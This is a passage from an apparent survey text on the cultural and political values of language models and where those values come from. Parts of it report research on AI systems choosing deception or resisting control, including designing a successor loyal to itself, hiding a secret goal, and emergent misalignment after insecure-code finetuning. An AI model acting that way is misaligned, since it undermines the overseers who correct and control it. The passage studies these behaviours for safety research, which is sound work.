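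The result is solid for these questions but narrower than the paper's title suggests. The World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to some of its questions about politics and security, and the researchers used only the section on ethics. A model could give answers close to Americans' on divorce and still match Beijing's position on Taiwan. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2, refused to answer some of the ethical questions, so the first comparison on that survey covers only 15 models. The study also includes only two countries, so a model whose answers resembled those of Swedes would probably count as American.

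The moral questionnaire is the weaker of the two tests, because even the Chinese respondents' average ratings were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The Chinese respondents evidently disagreed with each other a good deal, which makes any set of ratings look less similar to theirs. But the models' ratings were closer to the Americans' by a much larger margin, so this disagreement can't be the whole explanation.

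An older comparison, *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), similarly found that the answers of four Chinese models differed from those of Chinese survey respondents on every cultural dimension tested. But the human answers come from a study published in 2004, and Chinese opinion may have changed since the survey.

Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, put 260 World Values Survey items to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. This is compatible with the finding above. If models from different companies answer alike, a moderate effect of language is enough to outweigh the differences between them. Answers can also change between languages without getting much closer to what speakers of those languages believe.

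### How stable are the answers?

Critics of this research object that a model's answers depend too much on how the question is asked. Khan and colleagues tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These trivial changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries.

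Nguyen and Ahmad varied the wording of the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a question. They used ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, though it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, usually by a small amount. To summarise the problem, the researchers calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model $m$ and question $q$:

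$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio's numerator adds how much a model's answers vary across repeats of the same prompt to how much they vary across rewordings of it. The denominator is how much the models' average answers differ from each other. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences researchers wanted to interpret. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions.

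The ratio is a strict standard because its denominator measures disagreement among these 12 models, not among countries. A question on which all the models broadly agree can therefore fail even if each model's answer varies only a little.

Refusals also left two models without a position on the map. Llama 3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, wouldn't answer the question about national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish one culture from another, so a survey of only the models that answer them could give a misleading impression of models in general.

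A single test is not enough to conclude that a model is closer to Germany than to New Zealand. The broader finding is more reliable, because the positions in the table are averages over ten wordings and every model still falls on the same side of the map. But this result might depend on features the tests share, such as being in English and allowing only short, fixed answers.

The prompts also make it unclear what the test measures. Some of them, following the earlier study by Tao and colleagues, tell the model that it is an average or typical human being. Taken literally, this calls for an estimate of what the average person in the world thinks, and that estimate can be right or wrong. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models how "a population of adults" would answer, without naming a country. Their version of the map uses much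 smaller units, and the average country is 0.40 from its centre. The models' answers were on average between 0.49 and 0.62 from the countries' actual positions. An answer at the centre would have been closer, so the adults that models describe by default aren't the world's average adults.

### Estimating other people's morals

The largest test of models' estimates of moral values is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues asked models how the average person in each of 48 countries would respond to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers six kinds of moral concern.

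| Foundation | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Care | Compassion and avoiding harm to others |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution |
| Loyalty | Solidarity with one's own group |
| Authority | Deference to leaders and traditions |
| Purity | Sanctity and avoiding degradation |

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human answers came from 90,802 people and that the researchers weighted them to match each country's age and sex distribution. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and other versions of OpenAI's models to rate every statement from 1 to 5, ten times each. One full set is 36 statements × 48 countries × 10 repeats, or 17,280 answers, so the total of 103,680 corresponds to six sets. The team ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

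For each country, the researchers measured how far the model's six estimates $\hat{m}_f$ were from the survey averages $m_f$:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{f=1}^{6} \left(\hat{m}_f - m_f\right)^2}$$

This distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in the United States, Canada and Australia and underestimated that of people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate Westerners' concern with care and authority. They underestimated concern with equality and purity in most countries, and more so in less Western ones. Zewail and colleagues call this stereotyping because it resembles a familiar human error, in which people credit groups like their own with more good qualities and outsiders with fewer.

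The team then tested whether the errors came from using English. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. The same pattern appeared with a different questionnaire, which covers 63 countries and treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate. Atari, one of the researchers, adds that estimates may be more accurate for countries with a freer press, such as Sweden, though these countries also tend to be richer.

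The main human sample was recruited online, so it probably contains too many educated and internationally connected people. If such people are closer to Western views than their compatriots, the models' true errors for those countries could be even larger. The errors could also be smaller than they appear, because people in some countries may give high ratings to almost any statement, which would raise their apparent moral concern on all six foundations. Haslett and colleagues rescaled their data to remove the effect of this habit, but a comparison of overall moral concern depends on the raw ratings. Some of the underestimate might therefore be a failure to predict how people fill in questionnaires, though that wouldn't explain why the models did worse on purity than on care.

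All the models named in the study are now out of date. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail advises social scientists not to replace human participants with language models. That advice doesn't depend on which models were studied, because nobody can know that an estimate is right for a poorly documented country without asking people there.

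Researchers had already linked errors of this kind to missing text. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), by Kazemi and colleagues, examined whether the amount of digital material in a language affects how accurately a model represents its speakers' values. They asked models 94 World Values Survey questions for 21 country-language pairs, such as Kenya and Swahili, and told the model to answer as a citizen of the country. If the survey average was 8 out of 10 and the model answered 4, they recorded an error of (8 − 4) / 8 = 50%.

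This formula makes the error sizes hard to interpret. If the same ten-point scale were reversed, the survey average would be 3, the model's answer would be 7, and the error would be 133%. Countries whose people choose low numbers therefore seem harder to predict. Language is also a crude measure of what a model has read about a country, because much of the writing about Kenya, for example, is in English.

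### Newer models and published surveys

Models have since become much better at some of these estimates. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the moral judgements of many older or smaller models were almost uncorrelated, or negatively correlated, with those of the countries studied. Larger models with more post-training did substantially better, and did best on Western countries.

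In the most recent study, Daryani and colleagues asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5 about each of 40 countries. For each survey question, the model estimated what share of the population would choose each option, and the researchers averaged ten such estimates. When the prompt named the country, the models' estimates were on average between 0.15 (Gemini) and 0.24 (Qwen) from the country's latest surveyed position, compared with at least 0.49 when it named no country.

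The pattern of errors across countries had changed too. Iran was the most accurately placed country, with an average error of 0.09, although it is in the region where Zewail and colleagues found some of the largest errors. Thailand was the least accurately placed, at 0.40, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the worst five. A lack of digital text can't easily explain these large errors, since Japanese has more web pages per speaker than English does.

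Three of the four models placed countries slightly too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units, while Gemini did not. The values models express by default lean the same way, so they may be influencing the estimates. Claude understated how much countries differ on the traditional-to-secular axis, where its estimates varied only 65% as much as the survey results. For most other combinations of model and axis, the spread was about right.

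This result is much more favourable than that of Eriksson and colleagues, who found that recent models reproduced less than half of the variation in everyday norms. The difference may be due to how often the survey results are published. Country averages from the World Values Survey appear in papers, news stories and encyclopedia articles, so a model may recall that Swedes are secular and trusting because many authors have written it. Hardly anyone publishes ratings of how appropriate it is to argue at a party in Algeria. If this is the explanation, accuracy on the World Values Survey overstates how much models know about the same countries in general.

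Some evidence suggests that models hold more than a list of published survey results. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined the numbers that models compute internally when they process questions about different countries. For 903 pairs of countries, the researchers compared the distance between the two countries inside a model with the distance between them in the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.52, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance, and a relationship remained among pairs that were equally far apart geographically and in the same part of the world. A model could also learn this from published survey results, but only by absorbing them into its general picture of a country.

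Daryani and colleagues also asked the models to estimate each country's position at the time of earlier surveys, going back to about 1999. The models usually got the general direction of change right, which for most countries was towards secular and self-expression values. But for the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical estimate was only 45% (Claude) to 68% (Qwen) of the actual change.

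To test whether the models had the timing of value changes right, the researchers shuffled the order of each model's estimated changes. This should worsen the match with the survey if the model had the timing right rather than just the general trend. Shuffling made no significant difference for GPT or Qwen and a fairly small one for Claude and Gemini. Values in six countries, including India, Japan and Indonesia, had reversed direction at some point. The models reproduced both the reversal and at least half of the movement around it in only four of 24 attempts.

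When the prompt gave no year, the models' estimates best matched a survey 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, on average. Some of this lag is an artefact, because there is no later survey to match and even random errors can only make an estimate look older. Still, a user who asks what Koreans or Zimbabweans think today is likely to get an answer that barely reflects recent changes in the direction of opinion.

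### What does a forum approve of?

Online communities, like countries, have their own values, and their members constantly record approval through votes. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise what 15 Reddit communities like. The communities ranged from r/AskHistorians and r/legaladvice to r/socialism and a forum for players of the game Old School RuneScape. The benchmark has 75,000 comments from 2016 and 2017. Half scored in the top 5% for their community, and the other half scored below the 70th percentile.

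The researchers reported AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen approved comment above a randomly chosen one that was not approved. Random guessing gives 0.50. They trained four kinds of classifier on the votes, once on data from all 15 communities together and once on each community separately.

| Classifier | Pooled training | Separate training for each community |
|---|---|---|
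| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Separate training was better every time, but by only 0.01 for three of the four classifiers. Goyal and colleagues see this as support for giving each community its own model. Each separate classifier had only about a fifteenth as much data as the pooled one, which suggests that local examples are more useful than examples from elsewhere. Yet most of what the classifiers learned evidently holds across Reddit, since otherwise the pooled versions would have done much worse.

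General-purpose models given only a prompt did poorly. GPT-4o scored 0.58 when given just the comment, and 0.62 when also given a description of the community and the comment being replied to. GPT-5-mini scored 0.53 and 0.55. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. With simple prompts, the models rejected over 80% of the comments that communities had approved of.

That last number is partly due to the test's design. The researchers asked the models whether a comment was in the top 5% of its community, but half the comments in the dataset were. Answering no almost every time would be reasonable if only one comment in twenty qualified. The AUROC scores aren't quite comparable either, because the prompted models answered yes or no while the classifiers gave graded scores, which are easier to rank by. A fairer comparison is with two four-billion-parameter models that the researchers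 finetuned to answer with a label as well. These scored 0.64 and 0.65 on the comment alone, and 0.70 and 0.71 with the extra context. So training on votes does provide information that GPT-4o couldn't get from a description.

The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. The model often rejected short, witty or mildly profane comments as low-effort or unprofessional, and it dismissed gaming communities' inside jokes as irrelevant. On r/AskHistorians it made the opposite mistake and accepted comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. GPT-4o seemed to apply the same general idea of a good comment everywhere, one close to what assistants are trained to write. Politeness did not predict approval either, since a method that preferred less toxic comments scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

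Votes are an imperfect record of what a community values, since early comments get more of them and people tend to vote as others already have. The comments are also about a decade old, and neither GPT model is current.

### Good averages, missing disagreement

Models are much more accurate about the views of populations that pollsters and journalists have described at length. The clearest early example is silicon sampling, in which GPT-3 reproduced the distribution of Americans' answers to a national election survey, as Nguyen and Ahmad recount. Americans' voting preferences are among the most documented opinions in the world, so we would expect a model to have learned something about them. Recent models are also accurate about whole countries on the World Values Survey.

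But an accurate average can hide serious errors about the people behind it. Suppose a country has equal numbers of city and country dwellers, who rate the acceptability of divorce from 1 to 10. Half the city dwellers say 8 and half say 4, for an average of 6. Half the country dwellers say 6 and half say 2, for an average of 4. Statisticians split the variance of all the answers $Y$ into a part between the groups $G$ and a part within them:

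$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid G]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid G)\big]$$

In this example the variance is 1 between groups and 4 within them, for a total of 5. Suppose a model plays each resident and always gives the average answer for that person's group. It reproduces the national average and both group averages exactly, but only a fifth of the variance. In the real population, a randomly chosen country dweller is more accepting of divorce than a randomly chosen city dweller a quarter of the time, but in the simulated population this never happens. The simulation makes where people live seem to determine what they think, which is a stereotype even though every average is correct.

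The flattening gets worse if the model always gives the most likely answer instead of the average. In a group where 60% approve of something, all the simulated members would approve.

Abdurahman and colleagues reported in 2024 that when models stood in for human participants, their answers varied too little. In the same year, Bisbee and colleagues showed that simulated survey responses could match population averages and still be unreliable for statistical inference, which also depends on how people's answers vary. The lack of variation affects minorities within a group most, since a model simulating a hundred Moroccans may not include a single atheist.

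Asking a model the same question many times doesn't recover the missing disagreement, because random variation in its output needn't resemble differences between people. Daryani and colleagues cite earlier research which found that asking the model what share of people would choose each option works better, and they used this method themselves. But they then averaged each set of shares to place the country on the map. Their results show that recent models estimate a country's average opinion fairly accurately, but don't show how well the models estimate disagreement among its people.

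## Do a model's values come from its reading or from later training?

A model's default values could come mostly from pretraining or mostly from post-training. One position is that the model absorbs attitudes during pretraining, along with everything else in trillions of tokens of text, and that the much smaller post-training stage mainly changes its style. The opposite position is that a base model can continue a text in almost anybody's voice, so it has no settled values until a developer chooses the example answers and rewards for post-training. A developer who dislikes a model's values has to change the pretraining text if the first position is right, which is slow and expensive, but only has to change the post-training if the second is right.

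Models from two companies usually differ in both their reading and their later training, so comparing finished models can't show which stage their values come from. Experiments that vary one stage and keep the other the same are more informative.

### Changing the pretraining text

Feng, Park and colleagues reported an early experiment in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news sites and from Reddit. They then gave the models the political compass test, which uses agreement with 62 statements to place the respondent on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10.

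The models generally moved in the direction of their new text. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa from 2.97 on the social scale (fairly conservative) to −3.03 (fairly liberal). Most shifts were much smaller, with Reddit text changing RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average and news text by 0.64. Training on more text, or making more passes through it, did not push the model to the extremes. When finetuned to detect hate speech, the versions trained on left-leaning text did better on hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people, and those trained on right-leaning text did better on hate speech against white people. Both differences were less than two percentage points.

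As in the experiment with Chinese state media, the researchers added the new text on top of existing pretraining. So the results show that text alone can shift a model's politics, but that a modest amount of new text rarely reverses what a model has already learned.

Ordinary pretraining text has political leanings too. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the data behind three open model families and found 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the pretraining collections. Across eight policy issues, the positions of the Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 base models had correlations of about 0.9 with those in their own training text, and Olmo 3 kept the same leanings through its later training stages. The correlation for the third model, Pythia, was 0.66 and not statistically significant.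 But the collections are so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. The results are consistent with models getting their values from pretraining text, but they don't show that the text caused the models' views.

Training models from scratch is a cleaner test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for one kind of value, how an AI system behaves when it could gain by deceiving people or resisting their control. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on roughly 550 billion tokens each. The first got ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The third got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems behaved badly. The fourth got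 the same mix, except that the AI systems in its synthetic documents behaved well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

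| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the first model's 45% may reflect the lack of a clear tendency more than a bad one. The documents about bad behaviour made little difference. Those about good behaviour gave the model a strong tendency to behave well, even in scenarios the documents didn't cover. Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary web writing about AI does some harm.

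All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Most of the original gap remained, with the ordinarily pretrained model choosing the bad action 34% of the time under a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, compared with 9% for the model that had seen examples of well-behaved AI.

After post-training, the model given extra documents about badly behaved AI unexpectedly chose bad actions less often than the model with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear picture of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Bad examples had a lasting effect, however, when the researchers inserted them late in pretraining. Good examples also worked well when added late. A model that got them only in the last 1% of base training finished within about two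 percentage points of one that got ten times as many throughout.

This experiment didn't compare the stages equally, because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing harmful requests, and few dealt with deception or seeking power. Post-training aimed at those problems might have closed more of the gap. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run per condition. Still, all four models had identical post-training, so the remaining differences must come from what happened before it.

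### Reward models start with preferences of their own

Post-training also depends on pretraining through the reward model, which many developers use to score an assistant's answers so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. The reward model starts out as a pretrained language model. Developers then train it on pairs of answers until it gives higher scores to the ones that people (or other models) preferred.

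*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. The study used 54 prompts asking for the best or worst thing ever in one word, and compared how the models scored words that psychologists associate with two broad kinds of value. These are "agency", which covers individual goals and includes words such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion", which covers relationships and includes words such as "love" and "family".

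When prompted for the best thing ever, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values. One developer had built reward models on both Llama and Gemma using the same preference data. When prompted for the greatest thing ever, the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest.

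Llama-based models favor agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Among their ten highest-scoring answers, Llama-based models had on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words. The results for other moral words were also less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did for both the best thing and the worst thing, so part of that difference may be a general tendency to rank certain words highly.

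To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models underneath. They found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma give to these words as answers, both in the post-trained versions and in the versions with pretraining only. They also searched the whole shared vocabulary for the largest differences. In theory, reward training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Working backwards, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as the reward that would turn one model into the other. The researchers scored each word $y$ as

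$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p_y + q_y}{2}\,\left(\log q_y - \log p_y\right)$$

where $p_y$ is its probability under Gemma and $q_y$ its probability under Llama. The average at the front keeps words that neither model would ever say from dominating the list. If Llama answers with a word 10% of the time and Gemma 1%, the score is 0.055 × 2.3, or about 0.13. A word with probabilities of 0.001% and 0.0001% has the same ratio but a score ten thousand times smaller.

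"Freedom" ranked first as the greatest thing ever, and "Love" ranked last apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between different sizes of Llama and Gemma, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, about 100,000 pairs were needed to weaken the difference substantially. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did and still differed clearly from Llama after that much training data. A pair of reward models from other developers still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately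 preserves much of the original language model.

These reward models started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already post-trained, so their later training may have differed even though the preference data was identical. The main evidence that the difference comes from pretraining is that the versions with no post-training show a matching pattern. This evidence doesn't show which texts are responsible. The experiments also didn't include training assistants with these reward models, and an assistant might inherit much less of the difference than the one-word answers suggest.

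### Changing the later training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did the reverse, giving the same base models different post-training. They finetuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models separately on two popular sets of example answers. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that another OpenAI model wrote. Throughout training, they asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

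The two datasets produced different positions on immigration. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models had picked up the tendencies of their examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach views on immigration. Alpaca's examples supported most things, so some of what looks like a political view may be a habit of agreeing.

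Preference training came next and usually changed the models' values less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, but on climate change two of the three training methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. They attribute the generally small changes to standard preference datasets, in which the better and worse answers differ mostly in style and seldom in values. When they made pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, a method called DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. A method called PPO, which penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, left support unchanged at its usual setting. So raters from a narrow group may have little influence on a model's values if the answers they choose between express the same values.

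The strongest case for post-training comes from *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which compared the base and chat versions of models from seven companies. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft crosses a border and the other country shoots it down. The models had to say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Each country played both roles. The main results use the 31 scenarios in which models usually gave opposite answers to the two questions, as they would if they really preferred one country.

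The scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of favouring China divided by the probability of favouring the other country. Zero is neutral. To turn a score $L$ into a probability, use

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}}$$

The base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which corresponds to favouring China 46% of the time. The chat version scored +2.91, or 95%. The table gives the scores for all four Chinese models, with the equivalent probabilities in brackets.

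| Model | Developer | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 (46%) | +2.91 (95%) |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 (44%) | +0.17 (54%) |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 (19%) | −0.10 (48%) |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 (38%) | −0.72 (33%) |

After post-training, three of the four Chinese models became more favourable to China. The three Western models, Llama 3, Gemma 4 and France's Mistral 7B, all became less favourable, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of the seven models as moving towards their developer's country or region. But this count uses only favourability towards China, so Llama's shift doesn't show that it came to favour the United States. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives a probability of about 3%.

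Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and that result depends on the method. When Qwen could explain itself for a sentence or two before answering, its score fell to +0.84, and it chose China about as often as the other country. In the ordinary test, telling it to be neutral reduced its preference but didn't remove it.

Mistral favoured France only under French prompts, where it scored +0.45 (61%), compared with −1.46 (19%) in English. This is weak evidence that French brings out a national preference, because in English Mistral put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers, and the score ignores the rest. Five of the other six models also favoured France slightly under French prompts, and Google's Gemma did so more than Mistral. Mistral stands out for how much its score changed between languages.

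*Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), an audit of four leading models, also found mixed results. DeepSeek favours China but rates some Western leaders highly too.

The base models' neutrality is the most important evidence that values come from post-training, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because a base model could hold preferences that a two-option question doesn't draw out. Bladon and Bent accept this possibility, and they can't say which part of post-training caused the shifts or whether any company intended them.

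### How both positions can hold

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a way to reconcile these results. To predict text written by and about many kinds of people, a model has to learn to imitate many characters. On this account, post-training selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. A simplified version looks like this:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{answer} \mid c)$$

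Here $c$ is a character the model could imitate. Pretraining determines which characters are available, what each would say and how likely each is at the start. Post-training mostly changes $P(c)$, the probability of each character.

Suppose half of the characters that a base model can adopt for a news story side with China 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. The base model then sides with China half the time and looks neutral, even though none of its characters are neutral. If post-training raises the first group's share to 95%, the model sides with China 86% of the time without learning anything new about China. Qwen's jump could have happened this way, though nobody has shown that it did.

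Another of Bladon and Bent's tests fits this account. When they replaced the real countries with invented ones, the chat version of Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. No company could have taught its model about Zhaodong, so Qwen must have used associations with the sound of the name. A model most plausibly learns such associations in pretraining, but the preference itself was much stronger after post-training.

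The experiment with text about AI fits too, since documents about well-behaved AI make that character more available. Marks and colleagues recommend adding such text for traits that are rare in fiction, such as an AI's comfort with being switched off. They cite Tice and colleagues as evidence that both good and bad examples carry over to the finished assistant. The bad examples carried over only when they were inserted late.

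Marks and colleagues also cite research on models' internal workings, which finds that assistants reuse many of the patterns base models use to represent people and fictional characters. They caution that reused patterns may be easier to find than new ones, and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

Pretraining alone poorly explains Qwen's favouritism towards China, which its base version didn't show. It also can't explain why one base model became neutral on immigration after training on WildChat but more supportive after training on Alpaca, or why models name a narrower range of countries after finetuning.

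Post-training alone can't easily explain the split between agency and communion, which existed before post-training began and which neither Meta nor Google had an obvious reason to want. It also doesn't easily explain why Chinese models' ethical views resemble Americans', unless their developers trained them on American models' answers. When researchers began a reply for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous AI in stories and thought experiments. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded this answer.

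A combined account fits all these cases, but so far it has explained results more often than it has predicted them. Yi's move away from China could mean that 01.AI's training happened to select a different character, but nearly any other shift could be explained in a similar way. For a stricter test, researchers could take several base models whose pretraining text differs in known ways, predict which values each would show after several kinds of post-training, and then train them to check.

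## Why can a few narrow examples shift views on unrelated subjects?

Many companies adapt an existing model to their own work by finetuning it on a small set of examples about one subject. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that this can also substantially change the model's answers on unrelated subjects, which the companies don't expect. In one experiment, they finetuned GPT-4.1 on 50 answers about workplace policy in the voice of a progressive human-resources consultant. Afterwards its answers leaned further left on subjects the examples never mentioned, such as criminal justice and medicine. The leading explanation builds on the previous chapter's idea that later training makes a model favour some of the characters it can imitate.

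### Examples as evidence about an author

Someone who reads several newspaper columns against taxing capital can make a fair guess at the columnist's views on gun control. A language model learns to make similar guesses in pretraining, since they help it predict text. On the leading account, finetuning on narrow examples makes the model favour the kind of writer who would have produced them. This latent author has views on other subjects too, and the model starts to express them. Bayes' rule gives an idealised version:

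$$p(\text{author} \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{author}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{example}_i \mid \text{author})$$

Here $p(\text{author})$ is how probable a type of author is before finetuning, and $p(\text{example}_i \mid \text{author})$ is the probability that such an author would write the $i$-th example. *PICLe* (2024) applies the same idea to examples in a prompt, picking those that most favour the persona the user wants.

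Suppose there are only two types of author, a conservative economist and the model's usual assistant, and the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the economist. The economist is 5% more likely than the assistant to write each of 200 examples, so any single example is weak evidence. Together they multiply the odds by $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, which makes them about 17 to 1 in favour of the economist, a probability of about 95%. Most of the change happens quite suddenly. The economist's probability is still only 12% after 100 examples, and it passes 50% at the 142nd.

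This calculation overstates the effect because it treats every example as independent evidence. Developers often have one model write all the answers from one set of instructions, so the answers share a tone and draw on the same arguments. After 20 answers in the same dry prose, the next one adds little evidence. If the 200 examples carried only as much evidence as 50 independent ones, they would multiply the odds by about 11, and the odds would still be 87 to 1 against the economist.

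Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of the formula on examples in a prompt. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 answers from a persona, such as a narcissist, and then asked whether it would make various statements. The model's answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, much as in the worked case. But the logarithm of the odds grew more slowly than the number of examples. Once the researchers adjusted the formula for this, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data.

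Finetuning departs further from the ideal because it doesn't apply Bayes' rule. Each training step only makes the example answers a little more probable. Graham and colleagues made four passes through their examples. Repeated passes give no new evidence about who wrote the examples, but each one pushes the model further. The size of the push depends on settings such as the learning rate. Training can also change what an author would say, or teach the model new opinions about economics and nothing else. The formula explains how weak hints can add up to a large change, but it can't predict how far a particular model will move.

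The best-known precedent is emergent misalignment, in which narrow finetuning on harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by finetuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that these models gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that the author's apparent intent mattered more than the code. Later research, summarised in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), found that models move more easily towards general misalignment than towards misbehaviour on one subject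 only, even though a model could fit the examples by writing bad code and otherwise behaving as before. A plausible reason is that this narrow solution requires a model to learn both the bad behaviour and a rule that confines it to code. If every example is about code, nothing in the training rewards learning the rule.

### Economics, music and food safety

Insecure code is harmful in itself, so a careful developer might filter it out of the training data. Graham and colleagues asked whether examples that would pass such a filter can have a similar effect on a model's politics. They call this effect ideological generalisation.

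| Subject | Examples per set | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 200 | Right-leaning, left-leaning, balanced |
| Musical taste | 100 | Right-coded, left-coded |
| Musical aesthetics | 150 | Snobbish about classical music, open to all music |
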